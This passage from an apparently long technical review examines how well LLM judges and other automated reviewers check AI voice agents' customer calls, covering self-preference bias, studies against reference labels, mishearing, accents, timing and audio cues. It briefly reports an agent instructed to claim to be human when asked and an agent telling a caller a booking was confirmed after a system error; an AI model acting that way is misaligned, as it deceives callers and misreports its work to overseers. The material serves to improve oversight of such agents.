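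To measure the effect, the airline could rewrite a few hundred of its calls in a neutral tone, keep every fact and promise the same, and count how many verdicts change in each direction. If the polite versions pass much more often on questions that have nothing to do with tone, the reviewer is overrating politeness.

### Judges from the agent's own model family

The reviewer may be built on the same model as the agent, or a closely related one. A judge may pass its own family's work more often because it is biased or because that work is better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answers. Judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. A rubric barely reduced judges' preference for answers from exactly the same model,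 which was 1.26 positions without a rubric and 1.22 with one.

Self-preference varies by model and task. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much more a judge over-credits related models than others, as a ratio where 1 means no difference. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions that a program can verify, seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges scored between 1.03 and 1.11, and five of those scores were compatible with no preference. On programming tasks, GPT-5 scored 11.91. A ratio that high can occur when a judge seldom over-credits other models, so it doesn't necessarily mean that many verdicts were wrong.

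None of these studies used customer calls, and the Observe.AI test couldn't detect the effect because its agents were people. The IFEval result suggests that simple checks, such as whether the agent read the code back, leave less room for favouritism than ratings of overall quality. A judge built on a related model may also share the agent's misunderstandings. If the agent misreads an ambiguous refund clause, a judge using the same model may well misread it too and pass the call.

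*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends always using a judge from a different family. The airline could check whether this matters for its own calls by having judges from two families score the same sample. People would then listen to the calls the judges disagree on, without knowing which judge had passed them.

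## Reviews of real calls compared with reference labels

Real calls contain no planted violations, so researchers can test a reviewer only against reference labels added afterwards. Few such comparisons have been published. Two use calls that AI agents made to American health insurers, with labels that people checked. A third, from Dialpad, uses calls handled by human agents, with labels of unknown origin. Dialpad also tested reviewers on AI agents' conversations, but another LLM supplied those labels.

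### Fifty calls to insurers

Kulkarni and colleagues drew their 50 calls from more than 20,000 that an AI agent made for a health system between January and March 2025. They first removed duplicates and calls that broke off midway, had badly garbled transcripts or weren't in English. They then picked calls of different lengths and outcomes from the rest, so that the rarer branches of the script would appear. The sample therefore doesn't show how common each outcome is in live traffic. It also leaves out the calls that would probably be hardest to review, which a company that reviews every call can't exclude.

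Two trained staff members labelled each call independently, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. The paper also describes an LLM that extracts the record for each call before people validate it. If both annotators started from the same LLM-extracted record, some of their agreement came from that record.

DeepSeek models wrote another 1,000 synthetic calls. A program accepted a call only if its labels were well formed and followed the rules on which phases apply, but it couldn't check whether the labels matched what the speakers said. Annotators read about 100 of the synthetic calls and found only minor style faults, in about 6 per cent of them. The paper still uses the synthetic calls mainly to rank models and study their errors.

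### Finding where each phase starts and ends

In the first task, a model read the transcript and gave the first and last turn of each of 11 phases, or reported that the phase did not occur. For nine of the phases, both turns had to match the reference exactly. For the opening phone menu and the exchange of names at the end of the call, there was some leeway on the first turn, but the last turn had to match exactly.

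The main comparison covered six small, fast models from OpenAI and Google. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 72.7 per cent of phases correct, but it got every phase right in only 2 of the 50 calls, the 4 per cent expected when errors multiply across phases. The other five models got no call entirely right. Fifty real calls are too few to rank these models by how often they get a whole call right, because the true rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, and a model with no successes could still have a true rate of nearly 6 per cent.

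Even Gemini 2.5 Flash's 72.7 per cent needs care, because it includes credit for correctly reporting that a phase never happened. In 27 of the 50 calls the insurer could not find the patient's record, which ruled out the coverage question and all six drug phases. On the other calls the agents asked about coverage for 27 drugs, and the plans covered only 4 of them, so questions about restrictions and price rarely applied. By these counts, about 290 of the 550 reference labels are "this phase did not occur". A program that gave that answer every time would score about 53 per cent, roughly level with GPT-4o-mini (53.6) and well above GPT-4.1-nano (40.9). If Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised every absent phase, it correctly located only about 42 per cent of the phases that did occur.

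Most of its errors were small. When a phase had both a predicted and a reference span, the two overlapped well, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1. The start and end points were off by 23 turns, apparently summed over each call, or four to five turns for each phase that took place. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the whole-call failures to single-turn errors, often where the phone menu ends and a greeting begins, but the size of the start and end point errors suggests that some were larger.

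A human reviewer who is sent to turn 41 instead of turn 42 will still find the passage, so the 4 per cent doesn't mean that 96 per cent of reviews reach the wrong conclusion. An error like this matters more when the review checks the order of steps.

The synthetic calls were easier because they were shorter and had no long holds or repeated menus. Gemini 2.0 Flash got every boundary right in 15.2 per cent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 8.1 per cent, although their scores on single phases were almost the same (80.6 and 79.7). The difference must come from how the errors were spread across calls. For a company that wants whole calls right, a model whose mistakes are concentrated in a few calls is better than one that makes a single mistake in nearly every call.

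### Judging what happened in each phase

In the second task, the models receive the correct phase boundaries and judge only whether each phase passed on two criteria, information and procedure. The prompt printed in the paper has a place for the transcript but none for the boundaries, so it isn't clear how the models received them. The table shows the results for the 50 real calls as percentages.

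| Model | Information items | Whole call, information | Procedure items | Whole call, procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.5 | 88 | 92.9 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.8 | 80 | 88.7 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.0 | 74 | 84.9 | 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 26 | 80.7 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.8 | 22 | 73.1 | 72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79.2 | 46 | 68.0 | 54 |

Errors compound much less here than in the boundary task, because items that don't apply are left out of the score. About two information items applied in the average call. In the 27 calls without a patient record, only one applied, and the agent could pass it by giving any identifying detail. With two items, each correct 93.5 per cent of the time, about 87 per cent of calls would be correct, close to the 88 per cent observed.

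In the procedure column, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whole calls more accurately than single items. Each whole call gets one overall verdict, pass or fail, which can be correct even when some items are judged wrongly. For example, if a call fails because of one missing step, a reviewer that blames a different step still reaches the correct verdict.

Many of the calls probably did fail on procedure, because the agent's instructions didn't match the checklist, which the agent was never given. The checklist requires the agent to ask for the representative's name. The agent's instructions, which the paper prints in full, were to say goodbye if the insurer could find no record, with no mention of asking for the name. An agent that followed its instructions in those 27 calls would fail the procedural check in all of them, so a reviewer could get more than half of the overall verdicts right just by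 noticing the missing question.

On information, the weaker models' results suggest the opposite pattern. Two of them gave the right overall verdict in only 22 and 26 per cent of calls, far worse than tossing a coin. The paper doesn't give the share of calls that passed, but the most likely explanation is that most did and these models wrongly found a failure somewhere in them. If so, a program that passed every call might be right about three times in four, which would make 88 per cent less impressive.

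With only 50 calls, these results also have wide margins. The 95 per cent interval is about 76 to 95 per cent for the information verdict (44 calls of 50) and 86 to nearly 100 per cent for the procedure verdict (48 of 50). On the synthetic calls, which contain many more drug questions, the same model's item scores hardly changed, but its overall verdict scores fell to 80.6 per cent for information and 85.5 per cent for procedure. A company whose script has ten applicable steps in most calls would probably get verdict scores closer to those, or lower.

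None of the phases covers what the agent says about itself. The agent's instructions were to confirm that it was human if the representative wondered, so a call in which it did this would follow the script and could pass every phase.

### Checking the values an agent wrote down

A phase checklist can't catch a wrong value, such as the booking code in the refund call. In *Auto Review*, Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025) at Infinitus tested reviewers on this kind of error. Infinitus's AI agents phone insurers to verify patients' benefits. During each call, the agent records details such as the representative's name, a reference number and the patient's group number. Afterwards, a reviewer approves each value or passes it to a person. The reference labels are values that people had verified for 2,260 test calls from July 2024.

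The agent recorded 10.8 per cent of names, 12.9 per cent of reference numbers and 9.8 per cent of group numbers wrongly, often because the speech recogniser dropped a digit or confused similar sounds. Qamar and colleagues report precision and recall for approvals, so "precision" here means the share of approved values that are correct. The table applies their results to 1,000 names, of which 108 are wrong.

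| Reviewer | Wrong names approved | Names left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 108 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 78 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 160 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 35 | 210 |
| XGBoost (a feature-based classifier) | 27 | 383 |
| Gemini 1.5, extracting the name itself | 10 | 582 |

The trained GPT-3.5 has the paper's best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but it would approve nearly three quarters of the wrong names and over 40 per cent of the wrong reference and group numbers. Its F1 is high because it approves almost every correct value, and nine tenths of the values are correct. A program that approved every name unread would have an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the trained model and 0.78 for XGBoost, which catches three quarters of the wrong names. The number of errors let through is a much better guide than F1 for judging a reviewer meant to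 find errors.

The last two reviewers that use Gemini differ only in the question given to the model. In the first, the model sees the agent's value and decides whether it is right. In the second, the model extracts its own value from the transcript without seeing the agent's, and a program approves the agent's value only if the two match. The second method lets through far fewer errors but sends more than half of the names to people for review, since any mistake in the transcript produces a mismatch. Qamar and colleagues suggest using it only for the fields where an error would do the most harm. An airline could use it for booking codes and use the first method for callers' email addresses.

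The models are now old, and the company's full system adds checks that the paper doesn't measure. Every reviewer's score against the reference labels may also be slightly too high, if the people who verified the values could see the agent's version and missed some of the same wrong letters.

### Yes-or-no questions about human agents' calls

Laskar and colleagues at Dialpad compared nine decision models with thirteen generative models on the company's own data. Two of the tasks are close to script adherence. One covers 187 calls and has 1,036 questions about service quality. The other covers 263 calls and has 2,938 questions about whether the human agent carried out a particular step, such as verifying the caller's identity. None of the models was trained on these tasks.

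Qwen-3.8-27B, an open generative model, scored highest on the quality questions, at 88.1 per cent. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored highest on procedural steps, at 87.5 per cent. The leading decision models were less than a point behind, with Clef at 87.5 per cent on quality and JEV at 87.1 per cent on procedure.

The paper omits the share of "yes" answers, which is needed to interpret these figures. The share can be estimated from the paper's macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Macro-F1 drops below accuracy when one answer is rare and a model handles it poorly. On the quality questions, the two figures are almost identical for the best models, which is possible only if neither answer exceeds about 60 per cent of the labels. On procedural steps, macro-F1 is clearly lower than accuracy (81.3 against 87.2 for Qwen-3.8-27B). The more common answer there makes up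 roughly 72 to 78 per cent of the labels, an estimate based on several models' figures and the assumption that Dialpad pooled all the questions.

A program that always gave the more common answer would be right on about three quarters of the procedural questions but at most 60 per cent of the quality questions. Qwen-3.8-27B has an estimated kappa of about 0.76 on the quality questions and 0.63 on the procedural questions, although its accuracy is nearly the same on both.

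They also show differences between models with similar accuracy. Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna answered 87.2 and 86.7 per cent of procedural questions correctly, but Qwen got only about 56 to 71 per cent of the rarer answers right, compared with at least 79 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. If the rarer answer is "no, the agent skipped this step", these figures are the models' recall for skipped steps, and GPT-5.6-Luna is a much better reviewer. The paper doesn't report which answer is rarer, but a company can count how often each answer occurs in its own calls.

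The labels are a bigger problem. Laskar and colleagues describe them as stored operational labels whose annotation process is undocumented. People, an earlier model or both may have produced them, and there is no measure of how well two people would agree. Seven quite different models scored between 86.9 and 88.1 per cent on the quality questions. They may all find the same questions hard, but their scores would also cluster like this if about a tenth of the labels were wrong or arguable, in which case a better reviewer could not score much higher.

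### Accepting only the confident answers

Dialpad's results give some support to accepting a decision model's confident answers and passing the rest to a stronger model. On the quality and procedural questions, three leading decision models (JEV, OpenJev and Clef) were right on 91 to 96 per cent of the answers to which they gave a probability of 0.9 or more, compared with 85 to 88 per cent of all their answers.

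How much work this saves varies by task. When choosing one of 30 labels for a call's outcome, four of the leading decision models were that confident on only 14 to 28 per cent of calls, so most calls would still go to the stronger model. A fifth, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, was confident on 44 per cent but right on only three quarters of those. The method worked better for matching a customer's request to a list of intents. JEV was right on 97.1 per cent of its confident answers, compared with 78.7 per cent of all its answers. It made 14 confident errors, which implies that it was confident on about 480 of the 762 requests.

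In 12 of those 14 errors, the request matched none of the listed intents, but JEV picked one anyway. Eight of the nine decision models often did the same, recognising only 6 to 27 per cent of such requests. The ninth, Gemini-Decision-1, recognised 87 per cent, and Gemini-3.8-Flash recognised 85 per cent. The requests were synthetic, and the yes-or-no tasks had no "none of these" option, so the result doesn't transfer directly to script checks. Still, many script questions need a "not applicable" answer, as the insurer calls show. A decision model that fails to give that answer would pass or fail an agent on a step that never arose, possibly with high confidence. It is safer to have a program work out first whether the question applies.

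Routing also leaves the confident errors uncorrected. At 91 to 96 per cent accuracy, 4 to 9 of every 100 confident answers are wrong, so the company has to check a sample of them too. Laskar and colleagues applied a single cut-off to answers they had already collected and report no results for a combined system that sends the uncertain cases to a second model. Those cases are harder, so the second model would probably be less accurate on them than it is on average.

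### When another model supplies the reference labels

Dialpad's study also had models judge 8,600 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers, taken from the company's earlier test of support agents. The judges used the same questions and five ratings as that test, and a fixed rule turned their answers into pass or fail.

The reference labels were verdicts from a larger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a second reference. There were no human labels, so the scores measure how well a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, not whether either is right. A judge that corrected the reference's mistakes would score lower for doing so.

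GPT-5.6-Luna came closest to GPT-6.1-Sol on pass or fail, with 91.2 per cent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.65. Most of the conversations fail, which inflates raw agreement and makes it misleading for the lower-ranked models. The small decision model lev agreed with the reference on 83.4 per cent of conversations, compared with 78.9 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash, but lev's kappa was only 0.15, while Gemini-3.8-Flash's was 0.44.

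Averaged over all the judging tasks, including rating call summaries, the two large reference models agreed with each other at only 0.62. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol about as well, at 0.63. When judges disagree this much, only a person who checks the conversation can determine which is right.

Agreement was weakest on whether the agent kept to its prohibitions, the rating most relevant to safety. The rank correlation between JEV's ratings and the reference's, where 1 means identical order, was 0.85 for communication quality but only 0.30 for prohibitions. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the figures were 0.89 and 0.68. One reason may be that the agents differed little on prohibitions, since Laskar and colleagues found in the earlier study that judges gave nearly all agents high marks on them. But a company that relies on this rating to find rare, serious breaches has no evidence here that a cheap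 judge would find the same ones as an expensive judge.

The earlier study also shows how much an absolute pass rate depends on the judge. Five LLM judges scored the same 500 conversations held by GPT-5.4. The strictest passed 33.8 per cent and the most lenient passed 58.6 per cent. Across all the agents, pairs of judges had an average kappa of 0.52, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which come from the same developer, agreed most closely. All five judges still ranked GPT-5.4 first among 17 agents. An LLM judge without human labels may be good enough to choose between two agents whose performance differs widely, but "our agent passes 58 per cent of calls" means little without the judge's name and some measure of its accuracy.

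### Heavier and lighter reviewers

Dialpad's results show how models of different sizes perform on single questions and on whole workflows. The last column is the average of seven measures of agreement with GPT-6.1-Sol, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Quality questions (%) | Procedural steps (%) | Workflow agreement |
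|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 27 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 0.68 |
| Clef-Flash | 9 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 0.35 |
| OpenJev | 27 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 0.57 |
| OpenJev-Flash | 9 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 0.40 |
| lev | 4 | 77.0 | 83.0 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 27 | 88.1 | 87.2 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 9 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 2 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 0.12 |

Moving from 9 to 27 billion parameters adds only one to three points on procedural steps, though this is a fair part of the possible gain given a baseline of about 75 per cent. It adds two to six points on the quality questions. The smaller models fall much further behind on whole workflows, where Clef-Flash's agreement is only about half of Clef's.

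More expensive models were not reliably more accurate on single questions. Gemini-3.8-Flash costs about six times as much per request as GPT-6-Luna but scored lower on the quality questions (84.2 against 86.9 per cent). JEV, the cheapest of the commercial models, matched or beat most of the others on both kinds of question. Gemini-3.8-Flash was the best of these three at workflow judging, with an agreement of 0.73, against 0.66 for JEV and 0.58 for GPT-6-Luna.

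On the insurer calls, accuracy dropped more steeply for the smallest model. GPT-4.1-nano judged 68.0 per cent of procedure items correctly, compared with 88.7 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The model had to return verdicts for every phase in one answer while keeping track of which phases applied. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that merging several tasks into one longer prompt produced more malformed output and sometimes lower accuracy. Both findings suggest splitting a review into separate questions before paying for a larger model. Training the reviewer model can also help, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter reviewer in the planted-violation tests, but the GPT-3.5 model that Infinitus trained shows the need to check what the training rewards.

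There is little evidence on how the largest models perform on real calls. Four larger models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, placed phase boundaries only slightly better than the small models in the main comparison. Dialpad used its two strongest models only as references, so it did not score either on the quality and procedural questions. To find out whether such a model would find more violations, a company will have to test it on a few hundred of its own calls that people have labelled, including calls that its current reviewer passed.

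## Detecting miscommunication from transcripts and audio

In a non-understanding, the listener, whether a person or an agent, knows they haven't understood, as when an agent says "Sorry, I didn't catch that." In a misunderstanding, the listener wrongly thinks they have understood, as when the refund agent took a B for a D and carried on. A non-understanding usually leaves a trace because the listener asks the speaker to repeat the words. A misunderstanding leaves one only if the listener then says something that reveals the mistake, and the other side notices and objects.

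Linguists call fixing such problems repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) separates requests for clarification, which come straight after the unclear words, from corrections, which come after a reply reveals the misunderstanding. A passenger can spot a mistake if the agent reads back "R4TDQ9", but not if it just says "Thank you, I've got that". Callers misunderstand too, and someone who hears "fifty days" as "fifteen days" will say "okay" just like someone who heard correctly.

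Callers may also be less likely to point out misunderstandings to an AI agent. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which people talked with a software agent, either through a text window or through a person who spoke the agent's words aloud. They tried to clear up misunderstandings less often in the text window, and less often still when they knew that software had produced the words. If phone callers behave the same way, a transcript with no corrections is weaker evidence of understanding when the agent is an AI than when it is a human.

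### Signs in the record

A reviewer can look for several signs of trouble, all of which also have harmless causes.

| Sign | How to detect it | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | Either side asks for the same item again | The script requires a second confirmation |
| Correction | "No, I said B", or a later turn changes a value | The caller changed their mind |
| Rephrasing | Two caller turns with the same meaning | The caller is adding detail |
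| Talking over each other | Speech on both channels at once | The caller says "mm-hm" |
| Long silence | The gap between one turn and the reply | The caller is looking for a document |
| Mismatch with the tool log | The value spoken differs from the value entered | The agent turned "next Friday" into a date |

Tone can help identify requests for repair, in which a listener asks the speaker to repeat or clarify something. The word "what" can ask for a repeat or express surprise, and a transcript may not show which. In *Mm, Wat?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find these requests in Dutch conversations, and its results improved significantly when they added prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech.

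Signs of miscommunication are sparse in a conversation. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three LLMs rate how relevant each turn of a failed conversation was to the failure. In customer-support conversations, only 4.7 per cent of turns got a high rating, and the first of these came, on average, 73 per cent of the way through. In appointment-booking calls, the figures were 5.4 and 84 per cent. The LLMs already knew the outcome, so their ratings are only a rough guide. Still, averaging over all turns would hide such sparse evidence, and a misheard word may come long before anyone reacts to it.

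A repair attempt doesn't mean that the repair worked. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested how well voice agents take down details such as names, and found 347 details that the agents got wrong at first. The agents eventually corrected 10 per cent of these when they didn't attempt a repair, 26 per cent when they only read the value back, 24 per cent when they only asked for a spelling, and 35 per cent when they did both. They often repeated the error or made up a replacement. The agents chose when to check, and may have checked the harder cases more, so the figures don't isolate the effect of checking. But they do show that the correct answer to a rubric question such as "Did the agent read the code back?" can be "yes" when the code is still wrong.

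The recogniser can also mistranscribe the reply to a repair request. In an example from *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), the software asks a speaker to repeat the words before "so we". The speaker originally said "For I yeah the whistle", but the recogniser transcribes the reply as "For hell yeah, the whistle". The incorrect version is fluent English, so a reviewer that reads only the text has little reason to doubt it.

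### Breakdown detection

Researchers worked on a related problem, breakdown detection, well before LLM agents took phone calls. In the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, programs had to predict whether a chatbot's latest remark would stop the user from continuing the conversation smoothly. In one example, a chatbot says that it's nice to go shopping alone and, two turns later, that it's fun to go with somebody. In the challenge's fifth edition, from 2020, between 15 and 30 people labelled each chatbot turn as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or neither.

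Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, tested LLMs on this data and counted a turn as a breakdown if at least half of the people had chosen either of the first two labels. The best earlier classifier had scored 77.9 per cent on the English conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.0 per cent, and 85.5 per cent with a longer prompt tested on only a tenth of the data. The best result on the Japanese conversations, also on a tenth of the data, was 89.0 per cent. The reported F1 scores imply that about two thirds of the English turns were breakdowns, so a program that always answered "breakdown" would have scored about 66 per cent.

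Results vary a lot between set-ups. The LLM detector in *ChatChecker* (2025) misclassified about 33 per cent of the English cases and 15 per cent of the Japanese ones, and had particular difficulty identifying the type of error.

Ghassel and colleagues also used BETOLD, a set of 13,524 phone conversations with an automated agent. Here each label applies to a whole call, which counts as a failure if the caller hung up late in the conversation or was passed to a person. About a third of the calls failed. For privacy, the dataset contains the intent and details of each turn instead of the words. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the reported F1 scores, in per cent.

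| Detector | Accuracy | Failed calls found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no failure" | 67 | 0 | None raised |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 57 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.4 | 68 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the chatbot data | 67.2 | 74 | 50 |

The small trained model is no more accurate than a program that never flags anything, but it finds the most failed calls. GPT-4o is the most accurate of these models but misses more than two in five failed calls. Baidya and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy than any of these for a model they trained on call outcomes, at 79.7 per cent on BETOLD and 81.3 per cent on the customer-support conversations.

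These labels are better for detecting non-understanding than misunderstanding, because a caller who hangs up or asks for a person generally knows that something has gone wrong. The refund passenger thanked the agent, so BETOLD's rule would label that call a success, and a detector trained on such labels would pass similar calls. The chatbot labels would also miss the misunderstanding, since every remark in the refund call follows sensibly from the one before.

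### When the transcript repeats the agent's error

The agent's transcript and the tool log for the refund call both show R4TDQ9, so a reviewer that reads them finds nothing wrong, even if it uses a stronger LLM.

EVA-Bench, ServiceNow's test suite, assesses mishearing separately from an agent's faithfulness to its instructions and data. When an agent chains a speech recogniser to a language model, Bogavelli and colleagues score faithfulness against the transcript the language model read, because the model never received the audio. A separate check compares names, dates and codes in the transcript with what the simulated caller meant to say. Word error rate, the usual measure, is of little use for this because a transcript with one wrong character in a booking code scores almost perfectly.

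Across seven agents of this type, accuracy on these key details correlated strongly with task completion, at 0.93. Agents whose recognisers got fewer than 70 per cent of key details right completed 37 per cent of tasks, compared with 60 per cent for the rest. This is consistent with mishearing causing the failures but doesn't prove it, because there were only seven agents and they also used different language models.

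On a real call, a company can instead compare the agent's transcript with one that a different recogniser makes from the recording. Suppose the airline takes 1,000 booking codes and each recogniser gets 10 per cent of them wrong, independently of the other. The second transcript would differ from the agent's on at least 90 of the agent's 100 wrong codes and on about 90 of its 900 correct ones, so a person would have to listen to about 180 short clips to find 90 errors. In practice, the two recognisers would make some of the same errors, because a poor line makes B sound like D to any recogniser, so the comparison would catch fewer. The second recogniser should run without access to the agent's transcript, for the same reason that Infinitus's reviewer caught more wrong names when it extracted the name itself.

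The tool log can reveal a wrong code if the other system's reply depends on that code. In an example from *MTVA-Bench*, a caller wants to move a delivery. The recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong, the agent submits the number, the courier's system returns an error, and the agent tells the caller that everything is confirmed. A program can find the returned error in the log without any audio. The airline's refund form returned no error, so its log contains no such evidence.

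An agent's speech can also differ from its text. Bogavelli and colleagues found that most mistakes in agents' speech were wrong, missing or confused characters in details such as codes. A caller who hears the wrong confirmation code can't tell from context that it is wrong. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), an LLM judge read the models' text while human experts listened to their speech. In a few conversations the speech didn't match the text, so the judge and the experts were rating different content. Anyone who validates an automated reviewer against human ratings should check that both were based on the same evidence.

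### Accents and noise

Recognition errors don't affect all callers equally. EVA-Bench repeated 90 of its scenarios with simulated callers who had a French accent, with coffee-shop noise, and with both. The table shows the average fall in the share of tasks completed, in percentage points.

| Condition | Agents that chain a recogniser and a language model | Agents that take in sound directly |
|---|---|---|
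| French accent | 10 | No significant fall |
| Background noise | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 19 | Less than 5 |

The chained agents differed widely. With the accent alone, the worst lost 17 points.

Processing sound directly doesn't remove the problem, though. In *τ-Elicitation*, the gap between each agent's best-handled and worst-handled caller voices was 27 points for GPT, 28 for Gemini and 15 for Grok. None of the agents checked details more often with the voice it handled worst. The samples were small, and only Gemini's results varied between voices by more than chance could readily explain.

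Callers with an unfamiliar accent are more likely to have their details misheard, and a reviewer that relies on the agent's transcript is least able to detect the errors on those calls. The reviewer's overall accuracy hides this bias. A company that uses such a reviewer to compare failure rates between groups of callers could find no difference where a large one exists. To check, it could have people transcribe the names and codes in a random sample of recordings from each group.

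The airline could also add noise to calls it has already reviewed, transcribe them again and count how many verdicts change. This would adapt a method meant for testing agents to testing reviewers. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same agent the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with a degraded copy, then comparing completed tasks, wrong actions, recovery and caller effort.

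Some mishearings are obvious to the speaker. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-chat platform where people compare two spoken replies and say why they disliked the losing one, including whether the model misheard them. Misheard speech accounted for most of the losses early in conversations, while weak content mattered more after the tenth turn. Short utterances were especially hard to understand. Phone agents take names, dates and codes in similarly short turns, usually near the start of the call.

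### Timing faults

People normally leave gaps of only a few hundred milliseconds between turns, so interruptions and delays are noticeable on the phone, but most transcripts omit them. In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) measured both directly from the audio of simulated calls to a billing line. They ran 13 versions of one voice agent through 306 calls each. The calls combined 30 scenarios with American and British voices, and with clean audio, telephone audio or background chatter.

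A program used fixed definitions to detect timing failures. The agent talks over the caller if it starts at least half a second before the caller stops. A turn is slow if the reply takes more than 3 seconds or never comes. A call fails if it has even one slow turn, or if the agent talks over the caller at least twice and on at least a third of its turns. Tool records and an LLM judge covered other failures, such as false information and unauthorised changes.

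Thirty-three per cent of the failed calls failed only because of timing. Leaving timing out raised the average score by 24 points out of 100. The version built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score without timing, 66, but scored only 26 with it, because most of its calls contained a reply that took more than 3 seconds.

These figures depend largely on the decision to fail a call for a single slow reply. A caller who waits four seconds for a correct answer has had a worse call but may not have misunderstood anything. Some of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, also ran on a remote service that added delay. The figures are good evidence that transcripts omit timing faults, but much weaker evidence of how many calls involve miscommunication.

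Interruptions are more closely linked to miscommunication. Baali and Raj varied how long the agent waited in silence before assuming that the caller had finished. With the same language model, the score was 24 with a wait of 0.4 seconds, 39 with 0.7 seconds and 45 with 1.1 seconds. The shortest wait produced more interruptions and more replies to half-finished requests. If a caller pauses in the middle of a booking code, the agent could miss the second half.

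If the recording keeps the two speakers on separate channels, a simple program can find when each one starts and stops, without an AI model. Semantic failures are harder to detect. When Baali and Raj replaced their LLM judge with another small model, the two models agreed on 91 per cent of decisions about false information but only 68 per cent of decisions about context loss, where the caller corrects a detail and the agent later uses the old one. Context loss is one of the clearest signs of a misunderstanding, so it would be sensible to have people check a sample of those decisions before relying on them.

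### When the sound changes the right action

Sometimes the transcript is accurate but the right action depends on how the call sounds. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) introduces VoxParity, a test built from 183 scenarios in 14 sectors. Nearly all of them keep the caller's words the same but change the sound of the call, which changes the tool call the agent should make. In one, a customer tells a utility company to disconnect the supply on Friday. If a medical monitor is beeping in the background, the agent should put the disconnection on hold. Other scenarios include a second voice coaching the caller, noise over the name of a drug, and a child placing a bet.

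Mangla tested 28 AI systems that process audio directly. When the sound on a call called for protective action, they still carried out the routine request 41 per cent of the time. On ordinary versions of the same calls, they took unnecessary precautions 12 per cent of the time. A comparison system that worked from a transcript carried out the routine request on 58 per cent of the calls that needed protective action. Its speech recogniser, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, had left 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds out of the transcript.

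The test covers agents, not reviewers, but its design also has implications for review. If an agent schedules the disconnection on both versions of the utility call, it is right on one and wrong on the other. A reviewer that receives only the words, which are the same both times, can't tell the calls apart and must misjudge one. VoxParity can't show how often this happens, because Mangla chose scenarios in which the sound matters, and such calls may be rare.

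A reviewer that listens to the audio might not do much better. The four leading agents recognised most of the sounds but often failed to act on them. All four identified the medical monitor, but three still scheduled the disconnection. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would have raised their average score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for perfect decisions. Hearing the call helped the systems almost only where their instructions stated the relevant rule. If reviewers behave similarly, an audio recording and a general question about compliance won't be enough. The rubric would need specific questions, such as whether a second voice was telling the caller what to say.

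Written descriptions of the sound may be a cheaper option. On emotional calls with no stated rule, a text-only model given a description of the caller's delivery chose the right action 76 per cent of the time. No system that heard the audio without a description exceeded 57 per cent. Mangla wrote the descriptions from the scenario specifications, so they were more accurate than descriptions generated by a program would be. A company could still have an audio model add notes such as "second voice, whispering" to the transcript before the LLM judge reads it.

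Most of the voices in VoxParity are synthetic, and no person had rated 247 of its 309 scored clips. A Gemini model approved those 247, but it agreed with people only a third of the time on 61 clips that they did rate. Listeners identified the intended sound in 78 per cent of their judgments, so some of the agents' errors may come from clips that people would also misinterpret.

### Reviewers that listen

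EVA-Bench makes the most careful comparison of automated voice-agent judges with human raters. Bogavelli and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to calculate how closely the judges agreed with two linguists on four measures. For three of the measures, they used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more.

| Measure | Judge and linguist | Two linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to policy and data | 0.84 | 0.74 |
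| Progress of the conversation | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Conciseness | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of the agent's speech | 0.78 | 0.75 |

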